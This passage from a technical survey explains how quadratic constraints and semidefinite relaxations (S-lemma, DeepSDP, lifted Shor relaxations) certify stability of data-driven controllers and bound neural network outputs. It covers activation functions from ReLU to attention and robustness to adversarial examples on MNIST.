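$$\begin{bmatrix}P+yN_{11}&yN_{12}&0\\yN_{21}&yN_{22}&\begin{bmatrix}P\\L\end{bmatrix}\\0&\begin{bmatrix}P\\L\end{bmatrix}^\top&P\end{bmatrix}\succ0,$$

an LMI in $P$, $L$ and $y$, and $K=LP^{-1}$ is the controller. The size of the LMI doesn't depend on the number of measurements, so the method can handle large data sets. van Waarde and colleagues derive similar exact conditions for controllers that also limit the effect of disturbances.

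A system with one state and one input, $x(t+1)=ax(t)+bu(t)+e(t)$, needs just two experiments. Starting from $x=1$ with $u=0$, the next state is 1.5. From $x=0$ with $u=1$, it is 1. If the squares of the two noise values add up to at most $\delta^2$, the possible systems fill a disc:

$$(a-1.5)^2+(b-1)^2\le\delta^2 .$$

The controller $u=-1.5x$ gives $x(t+1)=(a-1.5b)\,x(t)$ apart from noise, so we need $(a-1.5b)^2<1$ on the whole disc. With $p=a-1.5$ and $q=b-1$, the certificate is

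$$1-(p-1.5q)^2+y\,(p^2+q^2-\delta^2)>0\quad\text{for all }p,q .$$

The multiplier $y$ must satisfy $y>1+1.5^2=3.25$ and $y\delta^2<1$, so one exists exactly when $\delta<1/\sqrt{3.25}\approx0.555$. For example, $y=3.5$ works for $\delta=0.5$. For $\delta\ge0.555$, no controller of the form $u=Kx$ stabilises every system in the disc.

The exactness depends on how we describe the noise. A limit on the total noise gives one matrix constraint, however long the experiment runs. A separate limit for each measurement describes many sensors better, but it gives one constraint per measurement. The matrix S-lemma covers only one constraint.

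## Describing activation functions by quadratic constraints

Control engineers use quadratic constraints to describe components of a system that they don't know exactly. In a trained neural network every parameter is known, but the network contains hundreds or thousands of nonlinear functions, too many to analyse case by case. We can replace these functions with the same kind of constraints.

A feedforward network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer applies a linear map, adds a constant vector, and then applies one simple function $\varphi$, the *activation function*, to every entry separately:

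$$w^0=x,\qquad v^k=W_kw^{k-1}+b_k,\qquad w^k=\varphi(v^k)\quad(k=1,\dots,L).$$

A final linear map turns $w^L$ into the output. Training fixes the matrices $W_k$ and the vectors $b_k$. Each entry of a layer is a *neuron*, with input $v$ and output $w=\varphi(v)$.

### Replacing a neuron by inequalities

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) keeps the network's linear maps but replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that all of the function's input-output pairs satisfy. As with the saturating motor in the first section, any claim that holds for all values satisfying the inequalities also holds for the network, but a claim that is true of the network may fail for values that satisfy the inequalities but that the network cannot produce.

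Every $v$ is a linear function of earlier outputs plus a constant, so an inequality that is quadratic in a neuron's $v$ and $w$ is also quadratic in the network's input and the neurons' outputs. The S-procedure therefore applies to the inequalities for all the neurons together. The matrix in the resulting LMI has one row for the constant 1, one for each input and one for each neuron.

Most activation functions have a slope restriction, so every chord of the graph has a slope between two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If we fix one end of the chord at a known point $(a,\varphi(a))$, we get

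$$\big(w-\varphi(a)-\alpha(v-a)\big)\big(w-\varphi(a)-\beta(v-a)\big)\le0.$$

The slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1, so setting $a=0$ gives the motor's sector condition $w(w-v)\le0$. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-v})$ equals $\tfrac12$ at zero and has slopes between 0 and $\tfrac14$, so its constraint is $(w-\tfrac12)(w-\tfrac12-\tfrac14v)\le0$.

On its own, the sector condition for tanh allows $v=w=10$, although tanh never exceeds 1. A bound on the values, $l\le w\le u$, fixes this and is also quadratic:

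$$(w-l)(w-u)\le0,$$

which for tanh is $w^2\le1$. Other choices of $a$ help too. At $v=2$, the two constraints so far allow any $w$ from 0 to 1. The slope constraint with $a=1$ raises the lower limit to $\tanh1\approx0.76$, while the true value is 0.96.

| Activation function | Slopes of chords | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\max(0,v)$ | 0 to 1 | at least 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, $\max(cv,v)$ with $0<c<1$ | $c$ to 1 | unbounded |
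| tanh | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to ¼ | 0 to 1 |
| GELU, $v$ times the normal distribution function | −0.13 to 1.13 | at least −0.17 |

GELU, which the language model GPT-2 uses, decreases slightly over some negative inputs before it rises. Its slope limits are therefore wider than ReLU's, and constraints derived for functions that never decrease don't apply to it.

### An exact description of ReLU

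The graph of ReLU consists of two half-lines, $w=0$ for negative inputs and $w=v$ for positive ones. Both lie on the boundary of the sector from 0 to 1, so the sector condition holds with equality. Three conditions describe the graph exactly:

$$w(w-v)=0,\qquad w\ge0,\qquad w\ge v.$$

The equation means that $w$ is either 0 or $v$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. Since the first condition is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign.

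Another way to write this is to split the input into its positive and negative parts. If $r=w-v$, then

$$v=w-r,\qquad w\ge0,\qquad r\ge0,\qquad wr=0.$$

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) starts from this form, and it also makes the products of constraints below easier to see.

The linear inequalities require the vector on which the matrices act to include the constant 1. In control theory, quadratic constraints often have no constant or linear terms, so they take the same value at $(v,w)$ and $(-v,-w)$. Any such constraint that ReLU satisfies is therefore also satisfied by its mirror image, $\min(0,v)$. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that, when there are at least two neurons, ReLU and its mirror image, each applied to every neuron, are the only functions that satisfy all the constraints of this kind that ReLU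 satisfies.

The S-procedure can still be inexact for the network even when the constraints describe each neuron exactly. Each neuron contributes several constraints, and a random point can satisfy all of them on average without lying on any ReLU graph.

### Bounds on a neuron's input

All the constraints so far hold for every input. If we know that $v$ stays in some interval, we can often replace them with tighter ones.

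Suppose that a tanh neuron has an input between 1 and 2. The ratio $\tanh(v)/v$ falls as $v$ moves away from zero, so on this interval it lies between $\tanh(2)/2\approx0.482$ and $\tanh(1)\approx0.762$. The local sector condition is

$$(w-0.482\,v)(w-0.762\,v)\le0,$$

and because tanh is increasing, the values satisfy $(w-0.761)(w-0.965)\le0$, with the limits rounded outwards to keep the constraint valid. At $v=1.5$, the global sector condition and $w^2\le1$ together allow any $w$ from 0 to 1. The local constraints allow only 0.761 to 0.965, and the true value is 0.905. (The formula that Fazlyab and colleagues print for intervals on one side of zero is correct only for positive ones. For negative intervals, the two sector limits change places.)

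ReLU gains from such bounds even though its description is already exact. If $-1\le v\le1$, then $w\le\tfrac12(1+v)$, and the S-procedure can prove this with the constraint $v^2\le1$:

$$\tfrac12(1+v)-w+w(w-v)+\tfrac14(v^2-1)=\big(w-\tfrac12v-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

Together with $w\ge0$ and $w\ge v$, this inequality describes a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph on this interval. Without a bound on $v$, $w$ has no linear upper limit, because a line above the whole graph would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above it for large positive inputs and at most 0 for large negative ones.

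*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) accordingly combines the exact description with a quadratic bound on every neuron's value.

The least computationally demanding way to find the intervals is to pass them forward through the network. If the outputs $w_1$ and $w_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $v=2w_1-w_2+\tfrac12$ lies between $-0.5$ and 2.5. This ignores any relation between the two outputs. If they are always equal, $v$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The excess width accumulates from layer to layer. Khalife and colleagues reduce it by using the S-procedure at each layer to bound combinations of outputs as well as single ones. On ACAS Xu, benchmark networks for aircraft collision avoidance, this makes the intervals 39% narrower on average at the fifth layer and 62% narrower at the sixth. The extra computation time also grows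 with depth, from 0.03 seconds per bound at the first layer to 14 seconds at the sixth.

If the interval for $v$ contains no negative values, the ReLU neuron is always on and $w=v$. If it contains no positive values, the neuron is always off and $w=0$. In both cases the neuron is linear on the interval, so we can absorb it into the neighbouring linear maps without any loss.

This can shrink the problem. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) studies a handwritten-digit classifier with one layer of 500 ReLU neurons. For all inputs within distance 0.1 of one particular image, only 26 of the neurons can switch between on and off. The semidefinite program for all 500 neurons was too large to solve, but the program for those 26 was small enough.

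### Two neurons with the same activation function

The constraints for single neurons ignore the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Take two neurons $i$ and $j$. The points $(v_i,w_i)$ and $(v_j,w_j)$ lie on one graph, so the chord between them obeys the slope restriction. With slopes between 0 and 1,

$$(w_i-w_j)\big(w_i-w_j-(v_i-v_j)\big)\le0.$$

If two tanh neurons both have input 1, the sector condition allows one output to be 0 and the other 1. The new constraint forces the outputs to be equal.

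For ReLU the new constraint is logically redundant, since the exact descriptions of the two neurons already imply it, but it can still help the S-procedure. Suppose a network computes $w_1-w_2$, where both neurons receive the same input $x$ with $x^2\le1$, so the output is always zero. Using only the constraints for the separate neurons, the S-procedure proves $w_1-w_2\le\tfrac12$. It can't prove a tighter bound from them, because if $(x,w_1,w_2)$ is $(1,1,0)$ or $(-1,0,0)$ with equal probability, all of these constraints hold on average and $w_1-w_2$ averages $\tfrac12$.

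The coupling constraint is $(w_1-w_2)^2\le0$, which this random point violates. With it, the S-procedure proves $w_1-w_2\le\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$:

$$\varepsilon-(w_1-w_2)+\frac1{4\varepsilon}(w_1-w_2)^2=\frac{(w_1-w_2-2\varepsilon)^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

The two neurons can be in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues couple neurons throughout the network and expect this to help most in deep networks. But each pair needs its own constraint and multiplier, and $n$ neurons form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That is 44,850 constraints for 300 neurons and 499,500 for 1,000. Khalife and colleagues therefore couple neurons only within small blocks, which have at most ten neurons in their ACAS Xu tests. They suggest, among other options, grouping neurons with similar incoming weights.

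### Products of nonnegative quantities

For ReLU, the coupling constraint is part of a larger family. In terms of the positive and negative parts $w$ and $r$, its left side is

$$(w_i-w_j)(r_i-r_j)=-w_ir_j-w_jr_i,$$

because $w_ir_i=w_jr_j=0$. The constraint thus adds up two facts, $w_ir_j\ge0$ and $w_jr_i\ge0$, which we could also use separately, with a multiplier for each. The products $w_iw_j$ and $r_ir_j$ are nonnegative too.

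Ebihara and colleagues collect 1, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ in one vector $z$, whose entries are all nonnegative. A symmetric matrix $Q$ is *copositive* if $z^\top Qz\ge0$ for every vector $z$ with nonnegative entries. Each copositive $Q$ therefore gives a valid constraint $-z^\top Qz\le0$ and can serve as the multiplier. These *copositive multipliers* include the coupling constraints and the form of the Zames–Falb multipliers that applies at a single instant.

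Testing whether a matrix is copositive is computationally hard in general (co-NP-complete). The usual substitute is to require $Q$ to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, which a semidefinite program can handle. Every copositive matrix up to size four is such a sum, but larger ones may not be.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe all the quadratic constraints without constant or linear terms that $n$ ReLU neurons satisfy. Once we fix which neurons are on, each input $v_i$ and output $w_i$ is a fixed multiple of $|v_i|$, so the constraint becomes a quadratic form in nonnegative numbers. The constraint is valid exactly when the matrix of this form is copositive for each of the $2^n$ on-off patterns. In a feedback loop with four ReLU neurons, the complete set proves stability up to a gain of about 1.10, while the copositive multipliers prove it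 only up to about 0.70. The complete set is practical only for small problems, since ten neurons already have 1,024 patterns.

When a network runs in a loop, its neurons produce signals over time, and products of values at different times are also nonnegative. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) uses these products to build dynamic constraints for several ReLU neurons together.

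### Comparing two evaluations

The constraints above concern a *single evaluation* of the network, with one input and the values it produces. To measure how sensitive a network is, we have to compare two evaluations. An *incremental constraint* is an inequality on the differences $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ between a neuron's values in the two. The slope restriction gives one directly, since the two evaluations are two points on the same graph:

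$$\Delta w\,(\Delta w-\Delta v)\le0.$$

The constants $b_k$ cancel from the differences, so a proof that uses such constraints covers all pairs of inputs. Taking differences also loses some information, because the output of a ReLU neuron is never negative but its change can have either sign.

Single-evaluation constraints don't automatically have incremental versions, and the coupling of two different neurons is one that doesn't carry over. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a different constraint on two neurons that is valid for differences:

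$$-(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2-2\,\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\le0.$$

If $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ have the same sign, so do $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$, and neither term is positive. If the signs differ, the slope restriction gives $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge\Delta v_1\Delta v_2$, and the left side is at most $-\Delta v_1^2-\Delta v_2^2$.

They also give the complete set of incremental constraints for ReLU, which requires $4^n$ copositivity conditions. On a small network with three neurons, the slope restriction alone bounds the Lipschitz constant by 1.2528, and adding the two-neuron constraint doesn't change the bound. The complete set lowers it to 1.1817, which agrees to four decimals with the largest ratio of output change to input change found among ten million random pairs of inputs. The standard incremental constraints therefore omit properties of ReLU that affect the bound, though nobody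 can yet use the complete set on a network of practical size.

### Fitting constraints to a curve

Smooth functions such as tanh have no exact quadratic description, but a computer can search for good approximate ones. Khalife and colleagues first choose sample points on the graph and outside it, and fit a quadratic function of $v$ and $w$ that separates the two groups as well as possible. Fitting it is a small convex problem with six unknown coefficients. The inequality could still fail between the samples, so they then prove it for the whole curve with a sum-of-squares certificate.

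Such certificates work only for polynomials. To handle tanh, the researchers therefore divide the interval from $-20$ to 20 into ten pieces, approximate tanh on each by a polynomial or a constant, and prove the inequality for every point within the approximation error. This gives eight fitted constraints, which they use together with $w^2\le1$.

With only the sector condition and $w^2\le1$, the output intervals of the random test networks were 39% to 95% wider than with the fitted constraints. This simpler description needed 40% to 95% less computing time, because each neuron has two multipliers instead of nine.

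### Sorting and attention

Some activation functions act on several numbers at once. *GroupSort* divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Designers use GroupSort in networks that must not amplify changes in their input. With groups of two it is called *MaxMin*, since it returns the larger number and then the smaller. MaxMin violates the slope restriction because an output can change when the corresponding input does not. If the first input stays at 1 and the second rises from 0 to 2, the first output rises from 1 to 2.

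We could rewrite MaxMin with ReLU functions:

$$\max(v_1,v_2)=v_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1-v_2),\qquad\min(v_1,v_2)=v_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2-v_1).$$

But if $v_1$ changes by 1 and $v_2$ stays the same, the slope restrictions on the two ReLU functions allow both outputs to change by 1. The best provable Lipschitz constant is then $\sqrt2$, although the true one is 1.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, use two properties of sorting instead. Sorting never increases the distance between two lists, and it never changes their sums. For each group, this gives

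$$\|\Delta w\|^2-\|\Delta v\|^2\le0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\Delta w_i=\sum_i\Delta v_i.$$

We can make the equation quadratic by squaring it or multiplying it by another linear expression, and its multipliers in the S-procedure may have either sign. The first constraint alone gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1.

MaxMin is also a special case of the *Householder activation*, which leaves vectors on one side of a plane through the origin unchanged and reflects those on the other side across the plane. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that two positive semidefinite conditions, one for each side, describe its complete set of single-evaluation constraints. Copositive matrices aren't needed because a quadratic form takes the same value at a vector and its negative, so a form that is nonnegative on one side of the plane is nonnegative everywhere.

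Attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words, involves exponentials and products of variables. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) bounds each exponential exactly from below with the exponential cone, a convex constraint that isn't quadratic, and from above with a straight line. The products between words are already quadratic, so lifting applies to them. Ataei proves that these products, rather than the exponentials, make certifying attention NP-hard.

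## Bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs

A trained network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy in which each pixel has changed by an amount too small to see. Researchers call such copies *adversarial examples*. Testing can find them but can't show there are none, since even a small image has far more variations than a computer could try. Ruling them out requires proving a claim about every input in a set.

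The *verification problem* is to decide whether the network's output lies in a given safe set for every input in a given input set. In image classification, the input set usually contains all images $x$ whose pixels each differ from those of a given image $\hat x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The network computes a score $s_j$ for each class $j$ and picks the class with the highest score. If $t$ is the correct class, the output is safe when $s_t\ge s_j$ for every other class $j$. For a network that classifies the ten digits, this means proving nine inequalities, each with its own certificate.

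A lower bound $d$ on $s_t-s_j$ over the whole input set is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. If the S-procedure proves such a bound with $d>0$, no permitted change can make the network prefer class $j$ to class $t$. Finding the largest valid $d$ is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so the methods below compute a smaller, provable $d$.

### One matrix inequality for the whole network

Fazlyab and colleagues call their method DeepSDP. It collects everything that happens in one evaluation of the network into a single vector,

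$$z=(1,\,x,\,w^1,\dots,w^L),$$

where $w^k$ holds the outputs of the neurons in layer $k$. Three fixed matrices pick out the parts that the constraints need. $E_{\rm in}z$ is $(1,x)$. $E_{\rm mid}z$ is $(1,v,w)$, where $v$ and $w$ list the inputs and outputs of all the neurons. $E_{\rm out}z$ is $(1,x,s)$. The network's weights and biases appear in $E_{\rm mid}$ and $E_{\rm out}$.

The method then looks for a matrix $P$ that describes the inputs and a matrix $Q$ that describes the activation functions. For the box of permitted images, $P$ is the matrix of

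$$\sum_j\gamma_j\,(x_j-l_j)(x_j-u_j),\qquad\gamma_j\ge0,$$

where $l_j=\hat x_j-\varepsilon$ and $u_j=\hat x_j+\varepsilon$. This sum is at most zero everywhere in the box. If all the $\gamma_j$ are positive, the points where it is at most zero form an ellipsoid through all the corners of the box, so the solver is in effect choosing the ellipsoid that best suits the claim. $Q$ is a weighted sum of the activation constraints from the previous section, again with one multiplier per constraint. Finally, $S$ is the matrix of the claim $f=s_t-s_j-d$. The condition is

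$$E_{\rm in}^\top P\,E_{\rm in}+E_{\rm mid}^\top Q\,E_{\rm mid}+E_{\rm out}^\top S\,E_{\rm out}\ \succeq\ 0 .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues write this inequality with all signs reversed. It is an LMI in the multipliers and $d$ jointly, so a semidefinite program can maximise $d$.

If the LMI holds, $f$ is nonnegative for every permitted input. Running the network on such an input gives a vector $z$, and multiplying the LMI by $z^\top$ on the left and $z$ on the right shows that the terms with $P$, $Q$ and $S$ add up to at least zero. The terms with $P$ and $Q$ are at most zero, because the input lies in the box and the neurons' values satisfy the activation constraints, so the term with $S$, which is $f$, must be nonnegative. The proof works for any depth and any activation function with valid quadratic constraints.

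For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels and a layer of 500 neurons, the matrix has 1,285 rows.

Other input sets need only a different $P$. A ball or an ellipsoid is described by one quadratic constraint, so it needs one multiplier. For a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply its linear inequalities in pairs. These products describe the polytope exactly, if no point violates all the inequalities at once. For a box with $n$ inputs, this method gives up to $2n^2-n$ constraints, but in their computations the $n$ constraints above gave equally good bounds.

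Bounding the outputs separately along several fixed directions gives a polytope that contains every possible output. With a further change of variables, the program can search for the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all.

### One neuron by hand

Take one neuron, $w=\max(0,x)$, whose input satisfies $x^2\le1$. Its output is at most 1, and the multipliers $\tfrac12$ and 1 prove it:

$$(1-w)+\tfrac12(x^2-1)+(w^2-xw)=\tfrac12(x-w)^2+\tfrac12(1-w)^2 .$$

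From left to right, the terms are the claim, the input constraint and the activation constraint. In DeepSDP's form, acting on $(1,x,w)$, the same sum reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-\tfrac12\\0&0&0\\-\tfrac12&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac12&0&0\\0&\tfrac12&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&-\tfrac12\\0&-\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&0&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

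The bound can't be improved, because $x=1$ gives $w=1$.

Does this always work for a single neuron? Suppose the input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, so that the largest output is $u$. With $p=x-u$ and $q=w-u$, the same kind of certificate is

$$(u-w)+\frac{(x-l)(x-u)}{u-l}+\frac{w^2-xw}{u}=\frac{p^2}{u-l}-\frac{pq}u+\frac{q^2}u .$$

The right side is nonnegative for all $p$ and $q$ exactly when $-l\le3u$, so the interval may reach up to three times as far below zero as above it. If it reaches further below zero, no multipliers prove $w\le u$, because a certificate must have a minimum of zero at $x=w=u$, and no multipliers that meet this condition do better than the ones above.

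The interval from $-\tfrac52$ to $\tfrac12$ is too lopsided. The largest output is $\tfrac12$, but the best provable bound is $\tfrac9{16}$:

$$\big(\tfrac9{16}-w\big)+\tfrac14\big(x+\tfrac52\big)\big(x-\tfrac12\big)+(w^2-xw)=\tfrac14(1+x-2w)^2 .$$

To see why, let $x$ be 1 with probability $\tfrac9{16}$ and $-1$ otherwise, and let $w=\max(0,x)$. The ReLU constraints hold at both points. Although $x=1$ lies outside the interval, $x=-1$ is far enough inside it that the input constraint holds on average, and $w$ averages $\tfrac9{16}$. The bound gets looser as the interval becomes more lopsided. For inputs between $-10$ and 1, the best bound is about 1.68.

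Linear programming over the triangle around the ReLU graph gives $w\le\tfrac12$. The S-procedure could prove the triangle's upper edge on the symmetric interval from $-1$ to 1, but it can't on this interval.

### The lifted relaxation and its geometry

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the attacker's problem. They maximise $s_j-s_t$ over all permitted inputs and all neuron values that obey the exact ReLU description, then lift this problem to obtain its Shor relaxation. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that if both methods use the same constraints, DeepSDP, which searches for multipliers, is the dual of the lifted program, which searches for a counterexample that need only satisfy the constraints on average.

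Raghunathan and colleagues also showed geometrically where the relaxation loses accuracy. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector $\mathbf e$, a neuron's input becomes a vector $\mathbf v$, and its output becomes a vector $\mathbf w$. The relaxation's values for the input and output are the components of $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf w$ along $\mathbf e$. The relaxation is exact if all the vectors lie on the line through $\mathbf e$, because they then behave like ordinary numbers.

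The ReLU equation $w(w-v)=0$ turns into a right angle between $\mathbf w$ and $\mathbf w-\mathbf v$. By Thales's theorem, $\mathbf w$ then lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to $\mathbf v$ as a diameter. This sphere has its centre at $\tfrac12\mathbf v$ and radius $\tfrac12\|\mathbf v\|$, so the output can be no larger than

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf e\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf e+\|\mathbf v\|\big).$$

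If $\mathbf v$ points along $\mathbf e$, this is just $v$. If $\mathbf v$ leans away from $\mathbf e$, its length exceeds its component and the neuron can output more than it should. A constraint $(v-l)(v-u)\le0$ on each neuron's input tightens the relaxation by limiting $\|\mathbf v\|^2$, which keeps the vectors short. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out such constraints for the hidden layers, they could no longer certify more than 10% of their test images.

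Since a linear program does better on a single neuron, the advantage of the semidefinite program has to come from several neurons together. Take the example that Raghunathan and colleagues plot, with inputs between $-1$ and 1:

$$w_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad w_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

How large can $w_1+w_2$ be? The true answer is 2. The linear program puts a separate triangle around each neuron, and at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ these triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, which gives 3. In the lifted relaxation, the two spheres depend on the same vectors $\mathbf x_1$ and $\mathbf x_2$, so

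$$w_1+w_2\ \le\ \mathbf x_1\cdot\mathbf e+\tfrac12\big(\|\mathbf x_1+\mathbf x_2\|+\|\mathbf x_1-\mathbf x_2\|\big).$$

The squares of the two lengths add up to $2\|\mathbf x_1\|^2+2\|\mathbf x_2\|^2\le4$, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The relaxation's bound is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. Setting $\mathbf x_1=\mathbf e$ and choosing $\mathbf x_2$ to be a unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf e$ attains this bound.

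This advantage grows with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the sum of the outputs for a layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and random weights of $\pm1$. The linear program's bound is at least $\tfrac12md$, because at $x=0$ it allows each neuron an output of $\tfrac12d$. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. If $m=d$, the semidefinite bound is smaller by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$.

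### Certified error rates on handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They used three networks that other methods had made robust. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained to minimise a bound on the worst-case error. The bound was based on the network's gradient in one case and on linear programming in the other. The third network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. The table shows the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify.

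| | Trained with gradient bound | Trained with linear programming | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear programming | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | – |
| *Error under attack* | *15%* | *18%* | *9%* |

The bottom row comes from an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the network's error and then moves it back into the permitted range. That row gives a lower limit on the true worst-case error, so the worst-case error of the network trained on attacks lies between 9% and 18%.

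The older certificates work well only on networks trained to make them work. Linear programming is exact when no neuron can switch between on and off, and training with it evidently reduced the number that can. For a typical input, 20% of that network's neurons can switch, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. The semidefinite relaxation works well without such training, and it gave better bounds than either of the other two methods even on the network trained with that method.

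For the images between the two limits, the attack fails but no certificate exists. Many of them may be close to being misclassified. Under attack, the correct class's average lead was 1.2 for images without a certificate and 4.5 for those with one, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the images without a certificate.

### A comparison from 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the lifted relaxation and with linear programming. For each depth they generated 100 networks with random weights, ten inputs and one output, and bounded the output over a box in which each input could change by 0.2. An exact solver found the true maximum for networks with up to two hidden layers. The table gives the averages.

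| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Lifted relaxation | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With one hidden layer, the semidefinite bounds from DeepSDP and the lifted relaxation are both within 6% of the true value. With two, DeepSDP's bound is 24% too high, the lifted relaxation's is 34% too high, and the linear programming bound is almost four times the true value. With five layers, the linear programming bound is nearly fourteen times DeepSDP's, but nobody knows how far DeepSDP's bound is from the true value.

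The two semidefinite methods are dual to each other, but their bounds differ because DeepSDP includes coupling constraints between pairs of neurons and the lifted relaxation of 2018 does not. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, coupling neurons within a layer made no visible difference, but coupling them across layers tightened the bounds considerably. They found that most of the individual couplings were unnecessary, but left open how to tell in advance which ones matter.

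The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because exact solvers have improved. The networks also had random weights, and training can make a network much easier to certify.

### When the relaxation is exact

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) considers the reverse problem of finding the smallest change to the input that brings the output within a distance $\rho$ of some target. An attack on a classifier is the limiting case in which $\rho$ grows and the ball around the target becomes a half-space. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of the change, and Zhang examines when this bound equals the true minimum.

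Consider one neuron with starting input $\hat x$ and target output $\hat w$, where $\hat w>\rho$. If $\hat x$ is below $\hat w-\rho$, the smallest change moves the input up to exactly $\hat w-\rho$. In the relaxation, the input is a vector $\mathbf x$, and Zhang allows $\mathbf w$ to lie anywhere in the ball with diameter from the origin to $\mathbf x$, subject to the linear constraints. The output can come within $\rho$ of the target only if

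$$\|\mathbf x-2\hat w\,\mathbf e\|-\|\mathbf x\|\ \le\ 2\rho .$$

The points where the two sides are equal form one sheet of a hyperboloid, the surface formed by rotating a hyperbola about its axis. The sheet's tip is the point $(\hat w-\rho)\,\mathbf e$, and the starting point $\hat x\,\mathbf e$ lies inside the sheet on its axis. The relaxation finds the point on the sheet nearest to the starting point. The bound is exact if that point is the tip, where the vectors line up with $\mathbf e$, and too low if it is on the side.

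From a point on the axis, the tip is the nearest point as long as its distance is less than the sheet's radius of curvature there, $(\hat w^2-\rho^2)/\rho$. Rearranged, this is Zhang's condition:

$$\hat w-\hat x\ <\ \frac{\hat w^2}\rho .$$

For a target of 1 and $\rho=\tfrac12$, the starting point $\hat x=-\tfrac12$ meets the condition, and the relaxation gives the true distance of 1. The starting point $\hat x=-2$ does not meet it, and the relaxation gives $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ instead of the true distance of 2.5. A strongly negative input also caused the loss in the lopsided interval above.

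For a whole hidden layer $\max(0,Wx)$, Zhang proves exactness under two conditions that together replace the one for a single neuron. Let $\hat w_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target vector $\hat w$, and let $\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The relaxation is exact if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat w_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|W\hat x-\hat w\|_\infty<\frac{\hat w_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},$$

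where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of a vector and the corresponding norm of a matrix. Zhang calls the assumptions mild, but they exclude a lot. The target must have every neuron switched on, and the inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. The radius must also be small, while an attack on a classifier corresponds to an infinite one.

Depth causes a different kind of loss. Applying ReLU a second time changes nothing, so the true answer stays the same. In the relaxation, though, the first neuron's output vector no longer has to lie in a ball around the target and only has to reach the sheet of a hyperboloid, as the input vector did before. A vector that tilts away from $\mathbf e$ requires a smaller change of input for its length. A tilted vector must be longer to reach the ball, and the extra length outweighs this reduction, but on the hyperboloid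 it may not. With a target of 1, $\rho=\tfrac12$ and a start at $-\tfrac12$, the bound drops from the true value of 1 to about 0.975.

Zhang tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. The target for each image was the network's response to a different image, and a solution counted as exact if its largest eigenvalue was more than a thousand times the next one. The success rate reached 100% for the first layer alone but was 0% for two or more layers, except when the starting image already met the target.

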